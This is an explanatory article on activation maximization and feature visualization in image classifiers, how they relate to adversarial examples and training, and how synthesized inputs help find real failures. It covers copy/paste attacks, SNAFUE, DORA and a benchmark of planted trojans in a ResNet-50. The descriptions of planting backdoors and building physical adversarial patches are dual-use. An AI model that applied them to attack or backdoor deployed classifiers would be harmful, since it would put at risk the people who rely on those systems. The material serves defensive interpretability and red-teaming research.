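# Training on Inputs Synthesized by Interpretability Tools Such as Activation Maximization

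## What are activation-maximizing inputs, and how do they differ from adversarial examples?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a program searches for an input, usually an image, that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. This activation-maximizing input gives some indication of what the part detects. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at particular orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the computational version in 2009.

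Since the search builds its input from scratch, it can reach inputs that no dataset contains, and a network may respond to some of them with high confidence for no good reason. Developers could therefore also use the tool to generate training data, or red-team data, meaning inputs that testers choose to provoke failures. Adversarial training, which trains a model on slightly altered images that it gets wrong, is a precedent. How far it applies here depends on how similar the two kinds of input are.

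### Classifiers, units and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The picture is given as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet classifier that researchers studied in much of the early work, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or about 155,000 numbers. It returns scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs.

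A neural network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, copies of a unit with the same weights operate at every position in the image and together form a channel. The last layer has one unit per class, and each unit's raw output is the score, or logit, for its class. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probability on the correct label falls.

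The gradient of a class score with respect to the image is another list of 155,000 numbers. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if the corresponding input number increased slightly. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one pass by working backwards through the layers. Activation maximization uses gradients to change the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training uses them to change the weights while the images stay fixed. The gradient can also be viewed as a picture. Zhang and Zhu (2019) plotted it pixel by pixel in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* and got cleaner outlines from adversarially trained networks.

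### How the search works

In its general form, activation maximization solves this problem:

x* = argmax over x of [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x ranges over possible images and f(x) is the response of the chosen part of the network. R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the image at which the bracket takes its largest value. No formula delivers that image directly, so the usual method is gradient ascent:

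1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f(x) − λR(x) with respect to every pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image, so that each pixel moves in the direction that raises the bracket.
5. Repeat until the response passes a threshold or the step budget runs out.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 optimization steps for their images in *Feature Visualization*, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The procedure finds a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, and a different starting point may lead to a different maximum. Gradients are convenient but optional, since an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images and keeps the high scorers can also find such images.

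Almost anything computed from the network can serve as f, including the activation of one unit or a whole channel, a class score, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searches for images whose internal activations point the same way as a vector that stands for a concept such as "car". Recent work often targets the latents of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into many directions, few of which are active at once. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) ran the search on one such latent, and random noise turned into circular shapes and then into the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Text requires a different search method because words cannot be changed in small steps.

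For class outputs, the search can also maximize either the logit or the softmax probability. The probability rises when the target logit goes up or the other logits go down, so a search on probability can succeed by lowering the other logits. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits, though they were unsure whether this was the reason or whether the softmax is harder to optimize through. A drawback of logits, according to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, is that an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

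If λ is zero, the result is usually static. The 2019 survey includes an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person can make out nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the name "fooling images" to pictures that people cannot recognize but a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Making them takes little computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) drew random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the classes.

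Researchers only partly understand why the search favours fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues point to the operations that convolutional networks use to shrink an image from layer to layer, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

### What each prior changes

A prior is any constraint that pushes the search towards natural-looking images, and feature visualization is activation maximization with a strong enough prior that people can interpret the result. In the 2019 survey's probabilistic formulation, each step moves the image towards a higher probability of belonging to the target class and a higher probability of occurring as an image at all. Leaving out the second probability amounts to assuming that all images, including static, are equally likely. Priors differ in how they model that probability.

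Smoothness penalties are part of R(x). Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes speckle more than flat areas. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect, and shrinking all pixels towards zero penalizes extreme values. These measures remove noise, but total variation and blurring also weaken edges, which are legitimate fine detail.

Random transformations change the quantity that the search maximizes. The program slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so a pattern survives only if it activates the unit across many of these small changes, which noise that depends on exact pixel positions does not do. Olah and colleagues shifted images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%.

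Another approach, Fourier parameterization, keeps the objective but represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies carried equal energy. This doesn't change which image is optimal, but gradient ascent takes a different path and tends to reach a smoother image. Olah's group could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or leads it to different maxima. A stricter version, magnitude-constrained optimization, fixes the strength of each wave and changes only its phase, which is roughly the position of its crests. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it on groups of neurons, with the justification that it keeps the image within the natural distribution. That claim seems too strong, since an image can have a natural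 mix of frequencies without depicting anything.

Compositional pattern-producing networks, or pattern networks, restrict the search further. A pattern network is a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, and the search adjusts its weights. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that this ties each pixel's colour to those of its neighbours and limits how complex the image can be. In the fooling-image experiments of 2014, evolving pixels directly gave a median confidence of 21.59% over the ImageNet classes after 20,000 generations, while evolving pattern networks gave 88.11% after 5,000. The pattern-network images had stripes, repeated motifs and sometimes the right colours, but people still could not name them. The encoding can produce recognizable objects, as human users of the website PicBreeder had shown by breeding them. So a prior can make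 images regular and the search far more effective without making the images natural. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the geometric structure in these pictures came from the search procedure and was not what fooled the network.

The strongest of these priors is an image generator, a second network trained on real pictures that turns a short code into an image. In a 2016 method that the survey describes, the code has 4,096 numbers. The search adjusts the code to increase the target network's response, using gradients passed back through both networks. It can therefore reach only images that the generator can produce. More recent methods use diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in stages. In *DEXTER* (2025), images from diffusion-guided search score 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for an early method with hand-designed penalties.

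A strong generator improves image quality, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the prior. The 2016 generator provides some evidence against this concern, because it could also draw blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images when optimizing for the target network required them. Hand-designed penalties have this problem too. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that they "may introduce external biases" and proposes a replacement. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) still uses them, visualizing sparse autoencoder latents with a Fourier parameterization, a penalty on the strength of the waves and another that favours dark backgrounds.

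### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong even though the correct label hasn't changed. In a 2013 case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a school bus but labelled a nearly identical copy "ostrich".

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and, in one step, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They also trained a model to minimize a mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on altered copies, generating new copies throughout training so that they stayed effective against the current version of the model. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this training reduced the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

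Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into the form that has since become standard:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The adversary adds the perturbation δ to the image, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, typically those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation in S that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and, after each one, moves the image back to the nearest point allowed under S. The label y stays the same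 after the perturbation, and the whole procedure relies on this.

### One search, four choices

The inner maximization is plainly close kin to activation maximization. Both freeze the weights and follow a gradient in the space of images.

Zhu and Cangelosi adapted activation maximization to produce adversarial examples. Their visualizations of the classes "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" started from random values and ran for 1,000 steps, with no limit on how far the image could change. For the attacks, they kept the same kind of objective, the logit of a chosen class, but started from photographs and ran only 30 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, they allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.01 for a convolutional network and 0.05 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They also added a total-variation penalty to keep the difference from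 the photograph smooth, whereas the visualizations had used a Fourier parameterization and random transformations. The ladybug was then classified as a monarch butterfly, the monarch as a pineapple and the pineapple as a ladybug, though to a person the photographs looked much as before. These three photographs are enough to show that the same kind of objective can produce both visualizations and adversarial examples, but Zhu and Cangelosi gave no success rate over a test set.

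| Choice | Activation-maximizing input | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually random noise | A real input |
| Permitted region | Any valid image, or any image the prior allows | Images very close to the starting point |
| Quantity maximized | The response of a unit, class score or direction | The loss on the correct label, or the score of a chosen wrong class |
| Correct label | None | That of the starting image |

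Activation-maximizing inputs and adversarial examples differ more in the region the optimization may search than in where it starts. Some feature visualizations start from an average of real photographs, and an attack may start from a random point near its source image. An activation-maximizing input can end up off-manifold, meaning far from the part of input space that natural data occupy, whereas a small perturbation leaves most of the original photograph intact.

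The third row also suggests the difference in the fourth. The loss L(θ, x + δ, y) depends on the correct label y, so it can't be computed without one. The response f(x) doesn't depend on a label, so an activation-maximizing search can run without anyone specifying a right answer. For a hidden unit in the middle of a network, it is hard to see what a right answer would mean.

### What label should an activation-maximizing input carry?

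A training example pairs an input with the answer the model should give. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a kind of active learning, in which new points are selected for labelling, except that a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. The rule is sound because S is small. If a person could not tell the altered bus from the original, then "bus" is still correct. An image that began as noise has no labelled neighbour to copy from, so whoever wants to train on it has to supply the label, and there are three candidates.

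One option is to label the images as belonging to none of the existing classes. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues did this by adding an extra class to the n existing ones and putting their fooling images into it. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss the same idea under the older name "rubbish class", and mention an alternative that needs no new output, which is to train the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the existing classes. Both approaches treat the image as showing none of those classes, which is reasonable if it looks like static but wrong if a generator has produced a convincing picture of one of them, such as a volcano.

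Another possible label is the class that the search was aiming for. The volcano picture then goes into the training set as a volcano, alongside the photographs. Labeling static this way would teach the model to keep making its mistake. Also, a model that already gives the volcano class a probability of 99.99% has a loss of about 0.0001 on the picture, so further training on it barely changes the weights. The label is more likely to help when training a different model. It is unavailable when the search targets a hidden unit or internal direction, because there is no target class.

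The remaining candidate is a corrected label, which someone assigns by examining the picture and recording what it shows, regardless of the class the search targeted. If a search for one class returns a recognizable object from another, the corrected label differs from the model's prediction, much as it does for an adversarial example. Correcting labels requires human effort or a second model that is more trusted than the first. It also requires pictures with recognizable content, so it depends heavily on the prior.

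The candidates can conflict over a single image. With moderate priors, the search for "bell pepper" tends to produce scattered fragments of shiny green skin rather than a whole pepper. Labellers might disagree about whether this is a bell pepper or nothing. Choosing a label means deciding what the model should have learned, and the search provides no information about that.

### Feature-level adversaries

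Some inputs fall between the two kinds. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made adversarial images by changing the internal state of an image generator, so that the alteration is a visible feature such as a pattern or an object part. In the version that worked best, the generator draws a square patch, and the program pastes it into a photograph, where it covers one sixteenth of the area. The search minimizes an average over many photographs, positions and small transformations:

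min over δ of E [ loss of the classifier on the target class + penalty ]

Here δ is the change to the generator's internal state. The attacker picks a wrong class as the target, and the loss is low when the classifier assigns the altered photograph to that class. The averaging rules out patches that work on only one picture. The penalty contains total variation and, optionally, three "disguise" terms, which reward a patch for looking realistic, for resembling a specific class, and for not resembling the target class. In one case, a patch of coloured circles made a network label bees as flies.

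The generator and the aim of producing something a person can describe come from feature visualization, while the underlying photograph and the wrong target class come from adversarial attacks. A patch can completely change the pixels it covers, so closeness in pixel values doesn't guarantee that the original label still holds. Casper and colleagues instead count an attack as successful when the network's answer differs from that of an oracle, such as a person. Most observers would still call a bee a bee with a patch over one sixteenth of the picture, but this requires a judgment about the picture, whereas with a very small perturbation it is close to automatic that the label holds. The disguise terms help because a patch that looked like a fly would make "fly" a defensible answer.

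### A linear example

A simple calculation shows how small changes and unrestricted search produce such large responses. Consider a single unit whose input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the activation is the weighted sum of the pixels. If the pixels of natural images are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, each product of weight and pixel has a standard deviation of 0.005. The sum of 10,000 independent products has a standard deviation √10,000 = 100 times as large, or 0.5, so nearly all natural images give activations between −1.5 and 1.5.

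The gradient with respect to the image is the list of weights. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient ascent moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign and raises the activation by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Three steps from a photograph move every pixel by 0.03, about four of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, and raise the activation by 3, or six standard deviations. Starting from uniform grey, the pixels reach their limits after 100 steps, when the activation is 100, or 200 standard deviations. The final image is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative. This is the same pattern as the change to the photograph, but 33 times stronger.

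The effect depends on the direction of each change. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.03 at random, the activation would typically shift by only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and a change of ε per input, the activation can grow by εmn. The total can therefore grow with the number of pixels even when the change to each pixel stays small. They demonstrated this in 2014 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel moved by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

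Among other things, the example leaves out the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels in natural images. Suppose that images consist of 10-by-10 blocks of uniform shade, and that the weights within each block share a sign. The standard deviation of the unit's activation on natural images is then 5 instead of 0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.03 still adds 3, but this is now well within the ordinary range, and the maximum of 100 is 20 standard deviations out instead of 200. So a unit is more vulnerable to small changes the more its weights respond to patterns that natural images hardly contain. A prior on the synthesized image can keep the search away from such patterns. If the signs of the weights are scattered at random and the prior forces the image to be uniform within each block, the search can reach only about 8. A penalty on large pixel values, by contrast, would make the optimal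 pattern fainter without changing its shape.

Real networks are also not linear. In a nearly linear network, a photograph and its adversarial copy would lie in the same linear region, a zone of input space in which the network acts as one weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, with more nonlinearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. High-dimensional sums may still account for much of the effect, but they cannot explain all of it. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so the starting point affects where the search ends, and a long search from noise need not end in a magnified version of a short search from a photograph. Some models behave quite differently far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a network whose units respond only near a stored point. It misclassified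 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Such units generalize poorly, which is one reason they are rare in practice.

Finally, the calculation uses no label. The altered photograph's content did not change, so one can at least ask whether the activation should have stayed the same. The image that reaches 100 has no earlier activation to compare with, and whether such a high activation is a fault depends on whether any input the model will receive in actual use can cause it.

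## Do these inputs reveal failures that real inputs can trigger?

When a synthesized input provokes a wrong answer, the error may be a real failure that natural inputs, or inputs an attacker could deliver, also trigger. It may instead be an artifact, triggered by synthesized inputs but by nothing the model would meet in use. Telling which it is requires a further test. Researchers can check a single finding by rebuilding the suspicious feature from ordinary photographs and seeing whether the model still errs. They can also plant known faults in a model and count how many a tool helps people find, which gives some idea of how much the tool misses.

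### From a synthesized feature to a pasted object

An early example of rebuilding a failure with real photographs comes from the activation atlas, a 2019 method for mapping the features that a classifier uses. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* groups similar activations from a million random ImageNet photographs and uses feature visualization to turn each group into a picture. Carter (2019), announcing the work for Google, noted that the atlas for "great white shark" contained water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something like a baseball. Perhaps the network confused the red stitching with the shark's open mouth. Pasting a patch of a baseball photograph into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

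The announcement describes this test on one image. The atlas also shows only activations from the sampled photographs, so it cannot reveal how the network responds to features those photographs lack.

Feature-level adversaries, the generator-drawn patches described earlier, don't need such a sample of activations. Casper and colleagues used the BigGAN generator and randomly blurred, rotated and recoloured the patches during the search to imitate varied viewing conditions. They optimized the patches on photographs of a single source class, such as bees, to find errors specific to that class. In a variant, the program overwrites part of the generator's internal state while the generator draws a whole scene, and can then cut out the 10% of pixels that changed most to use as a patch of any shape.

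When the team pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class instead of the patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so the patches do not work merely as small pictures of it. The patches also worked when printed. The team printed the best ten of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack, and the average confidence in the target class was 0.312. An attacker could therefore deliver such inputs, although the results varied widely between photographs (standard deviation 0.318).

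This leaves open why a patch works. A person may see coloured balls in it while the classifier responds to a fine pattern the person overlooks. Casper's group tested for this with copy/paste attacks. A person studies a set of synthesized patches, names a natural object they resemble, pastes an ordinary photograph of that object into source images and checks how the classifier labels the results. If the photograph also causes the misclassification, the person has understood the feature well enough to predict a new error.

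The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The classifier, a widely used convolutional network called ResNet-50, labelled one photograph a bee with 55% confidence. When the team pasted a traffic light into the photograph, the classifier labelled it a fly with 97% confidence. Using the same method, the team found that a blue object could make the classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African one.

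These examples are favourable because, for most attacks, the team allowed itself ten natural patches and displayed the six source images, out of 50, on which confidence in the target class rose most. A camera is also unlikely to record a bee with a traffic light stuck over part of the picture. The test shows that natural objects can trigger the error, but it doesn't measure how often natural scenes do. Attackers have less need for a plausible scene, and people have already inserted pictures into pornographic images to get them past content filters.

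### Why a picture of "fly" did not show the traffic light

Ordinary activation maximization on the class score is a simpler way to look for such features. Casper and colleagues tried it on the same pairs of classes, producing six images each for "bee" and "fly". They saw limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the fly images. The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

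Their explanation is that a class visualization shows what is typical of the target class, whereas the patch search looks for what must be added to a particular kind of photograph. This difference matters most when the two classes are alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wings and legs add 10 to both the "fly" and "bee" logits, while coloured circles add 3 to "fly" and nothing to "bee". A search that maximizes the "fly" logit will fill the picture with wings and legs because they raise it more. But pasting them onto a photograph of a bee raises both logits equally, so the choice between the classes doesn't change. The circles raise "fly" by 3 relative to "bee", which multiplies the odds of "fly" against "bee" by e³, or about 20. A classifier that had been evenly split would then favour "fly" by about 95% to 5%.

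The choice of objective can therefore matter as much as the prior for red-teaming. A search for "whatever most resembles a fly" may miss the error even when it produces clear and faithful pictures, because the error depends on a combination of features and the search doesn't involve a bee. However, the comparison is subjective and covers only a handful of class pairs, and class visualizations can still reveal associations that don't depend on the rest of the photograph.

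### Automating the search for natural objects

Copy/paste attacks originally needed a person to look at the patches and guess what to paste. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduced SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"), which removes this step. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) give the details in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

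SNAFUE first synthesizes ten feature-level patches for a given source and target class. It runs them through the classifier and records the activations in the last layer before the class scores. It does the same for 265,457 natural images and compares the two sets by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of activations point in the same direction. It keeps the 300 closest natural images, excluding any for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten guesses. It then pastes each remaining image at random positions into 50 source photographs and selects the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class.

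The comparison gives the most weight to activations that the ten synthetic patches share. For activation j, the program divides the spread across the patches by the mean to get cⱼ, then sets the weight to 1 − cⱼ, or to zero if cⱼ exceeds 1. Patches that fooled the classifier more also get more weight.

Casper and colleagues first used SNAFUE on the nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks that they knew of, three of them from the activation atlas work. It found working natural patches for all nine, and in most cases these resembled the objects people had used in the original attacks. The team then ran 5,000 attacks on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, 3,451, or 6.9%, fooled the network on at least half of the source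 images. Patches cut from photographs of the target class itself did so 10.4% of the time, so patches showing something else were about two thirds as likely to work.

Many of the patches had an obvious common theme. Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles, presumably because cats tend to appear with cartons, and children with tricycles, in the training photographs. Other errors seem to come from how the network represents shapes and colours. For example, black and white birds suggested killer whales, and red and orange cars suggested fiddler crabs.

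Results were much weaker for unrelated classes. The team paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, out of concern that a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian. The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source images, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. About 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one image, but this is a weak test because each was tried on 50. The success of synthetic patches was a poor guide here to how reliably natural objects would cause the same error. Either the candidate images did not include the right object, or the synthetic patches worked partly through details that natural objects lack.

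SNAFUE can also overlook a feature that is in its collection. When the team added four planted trigger patches to the candidates, the method's top ten results included the true trigger for only two of the four. Sometimes the results were useless because they were unsurprising. For example, a search for images that would make the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants returned pictures of African elephants.

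### Written labels, watermarks and missing buckles

Visualizing internal units has also led researchers to a weakness they could check on photographs. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, has units that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word. Goh and colleagues described these multimodal neurons in 2021 and showed that the overlap causes errors. The model classified an apple with a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. The attack requires no generator or image editing, so real inputs can trigger this failure.

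Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, looked for suspicious units automatically. Their method synthesizes a few activation-maximizing inputs for every unit in a layer and measures how all the other units respond to them. The distance between units i and j is

d(i, j) = √(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / √2

where rᵢ lists the average response of every unit in the layer to the inputs synthesized for unit i. Units that respond to similar things end up close together, and an outlier detector picks out the ones that are far from the rest. The idea is that features irrelevant to the task, such as watermarks, will often be among the outliers.

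In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Bykov and colleagues found an outlier unit whose synthesized images contained shapes like Chinese characters. They inserted random Chinese characters into copies of ordinary images and measured how well the unit's activation alone separated the copies from the originals. The unit scored 0.94 by area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A unit in another network, DenseNet-121, detected Latin text with a score of 0.84. After they fine-tuned all of that network's weights on chest X-rays, the score was still 0.81.

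These tests confirm that the units respond to text in realistic images, so the response is not an artifact. They do not directly show that the text causes misclassification. The network mostly classified the synthesized images for the Chinese-character units as "carton" or one of a few other classes, which fits an earlier finding by other researchers that Chinese watermarks push ImageNet classifiers towards "carton". But there is no measurement of how often a printed marker changes the X-ray model's diagnosis.

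Bykov's group also prefers synthesized inputs for this kind of search because a collection of natural photographs may not contain what a unit responds to. One CLIP unit responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet contains no pictures from the films. The ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are therefore misleading, while the synthesized image shows the theme recognizably.

A third approach starts from errors that have already occurred. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated each unit of an adversarially trained network, and looked for units whose activation was associated with errors in a standard ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of photographs labelled "purse". Among those that activated one unit only weakly, it misclassified 42%, and this group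 contained 64% of all its errors on purses.

To identify what the unit detected, Singla's group used the photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the same photographs that gradient ascent had altered to activate the unit more. All three indicated the buckle, so the ResNet-50 appears to do worse on purses without one. These errors are real, since they occur on unedited photographs, but those photographs exposed them, and activation maximization only helped to name the feature. The analysis is also correlational, and purses without buckles may differ in other ways that make them harder to classify.

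### The trojan benchmark

These cases don't show how many failures the tools miss, because nobody has a complete list of a network's natural faults. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 12 known faults, called trojans or backdoors, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a planted association between a trigger feature and a wrong output. They trained the network for two more passes through the data, with a small share of the examples altered to teach it the trojans. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

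| Type | Trigger | Planted error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any image → bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image → albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallet → orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolf → goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image → vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image → ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy bank → ruler | 96.0% |
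| Style | Wood grain | Ladle → capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any image → cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any image → bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any image → cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any image → spoonbill | 42.8% |

For a patch trojan, the team pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. For a style trojan, it redrew the whole image in the texture of another, also in one of every 3,000. For a natural-feature trojan, it edited no images and only relabelled about one in 1,500 images that already contained the object. Natural-feature trojans are probably the most realistic kind, since networks learn ordinary associations, such as forks with food, in much the same way. When a trojan was meant to work on only one class, such as wallets, the team also put the trigger into images of other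 classes without changing their labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

The team then used nine synthesis methods to try to reconstruct the triggers. Four were feature visualizations, which maximized either the target class score or the activations of inner neurons, using either a Fourier parameterization or a pattern network. TABOR, a method from security research, searches directly for a small trigger. Another method optimized the pixels of an adversarial patch. The remaining three were the feature-level adversaries of 2021, a new version that retrains the generator to produce many patches, and SNAFUE. The team generated 100 images per trojan with each method and kept the ten with the best loss.

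The judges were 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, they chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With 100 people per question, the standard error of each result is at most 5 percentage points.

No single method let people identify the triggers more than half the time on average. The best were the class-score visualizations with a pattern network and the three methods based on feature-level adversaries, including SNAFUE. According to the report on a later competition, the top score was 49%. If everyone who did not recognize the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from recognizing it. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin.

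None of the methods succeeded on the four style trojans, so an average over all 12 trojans understates how well the better methods did on objects. If people were at chance on the style trojans, an overall score of 49% implies about 67% on the other eight. This figure is rough because people shown an unhelpful picture do not guess at random. The team suspects that TABOR's images, which looked essentially like noise, sometimes happened to resemble the correct answer more than the alternatives.

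For comparison, the team tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the output. These methods were given images that already contained the patch triggers, yet most struggled to locate the triggers better than a simple edge detector did. The synthesis methods had no such images, so even their modest scores are some evidence that they can reveal triggers.

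### Why some visualizations failed

The Fourier visualizations showed no convincing success, even when they targeted the same class scores as the pattern networks. Since the objective was the same, the difference presumably comes from the parameterization or its implementation. Casper's team does not explain the difference further. One plausible reason is that a pattern network can only draw fairly regular shapes and areas of colour, which suits triggers such as a green star, while a Fourier image can fill the frame with many overlapping fragments.

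Activation maximization may also show the wrong features. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered the later competition with their own visualization method, found that maximizing a class logit tended to bring out the ordinary features of the class and obscure subtler ones such as trojans. For example, a network that has learned to label forks "cicada" must still represent far more real cicadas than forks.

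Images synthesized to activate inner neurons revealed trojan triggers less well than images synthesized to maximize class scores. Casper and colleagues offer two likely reasons. A network usually recognizes a feature through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so an image made from a single neuron may not show the trigger. Visualizing ten neurons also produces many images unrelated to the trojan, which distract the viewer.

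The way the team chose the neurons may have contributed to the poor result. It ran ordinary validation images through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in turn, and picked the ten neurons that raised the target class score most on average. A neuron that responds only to a smiley emoji would have zero activation on nearly all of those images, so doubling it would change nothing. The procedure would therefore tend to pick neurons that respond to ordinary features of the target class. The visualization software also sometimes failed on inner neurons and returned plain grey images, which could explain part of the poor result.

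### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and response. The tests also provided help that a developer would lack: the tools were given the target class and, where it mattered, the source class, and participants had eight options to choose from. However, Casper and colleagues do not consider failure on 12 trojans strong evidence that a tool is useless.

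*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest with four further trojans and no multiple-choice options. The organizers revealed the target classes but kept the triggers secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18% to 40% of images. SNAFUE led to one correct guess out of four. Tagade and Rumbelow's visualizations led to three, as did a method that refines a synthesized trigger with a diffusion model. An improved version of the retrained generator led to all four and set a new record on the original 12 trojans. People still could not reliably identify the style triggers, either because current tools handle them badly or because they are too hard for people to recognize.

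*TextCAVs* (2024), the other entry to find all four, uses words instead of synthesized images. It turns words into directions in the network's activation space and measures how sensitive a class score is to each. To find trojans automatically, it lists the concepts that affect the trojaned network but not an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. The winning generator method also used a clean network for comparison. This is a considerable advantage, but it is not available for natural faults, because a clean network of the same kind may well share them. The contest therefore shows that the tools had improved at finding planted differences between two networks, but it shows less about how they would do on an ordinary model.

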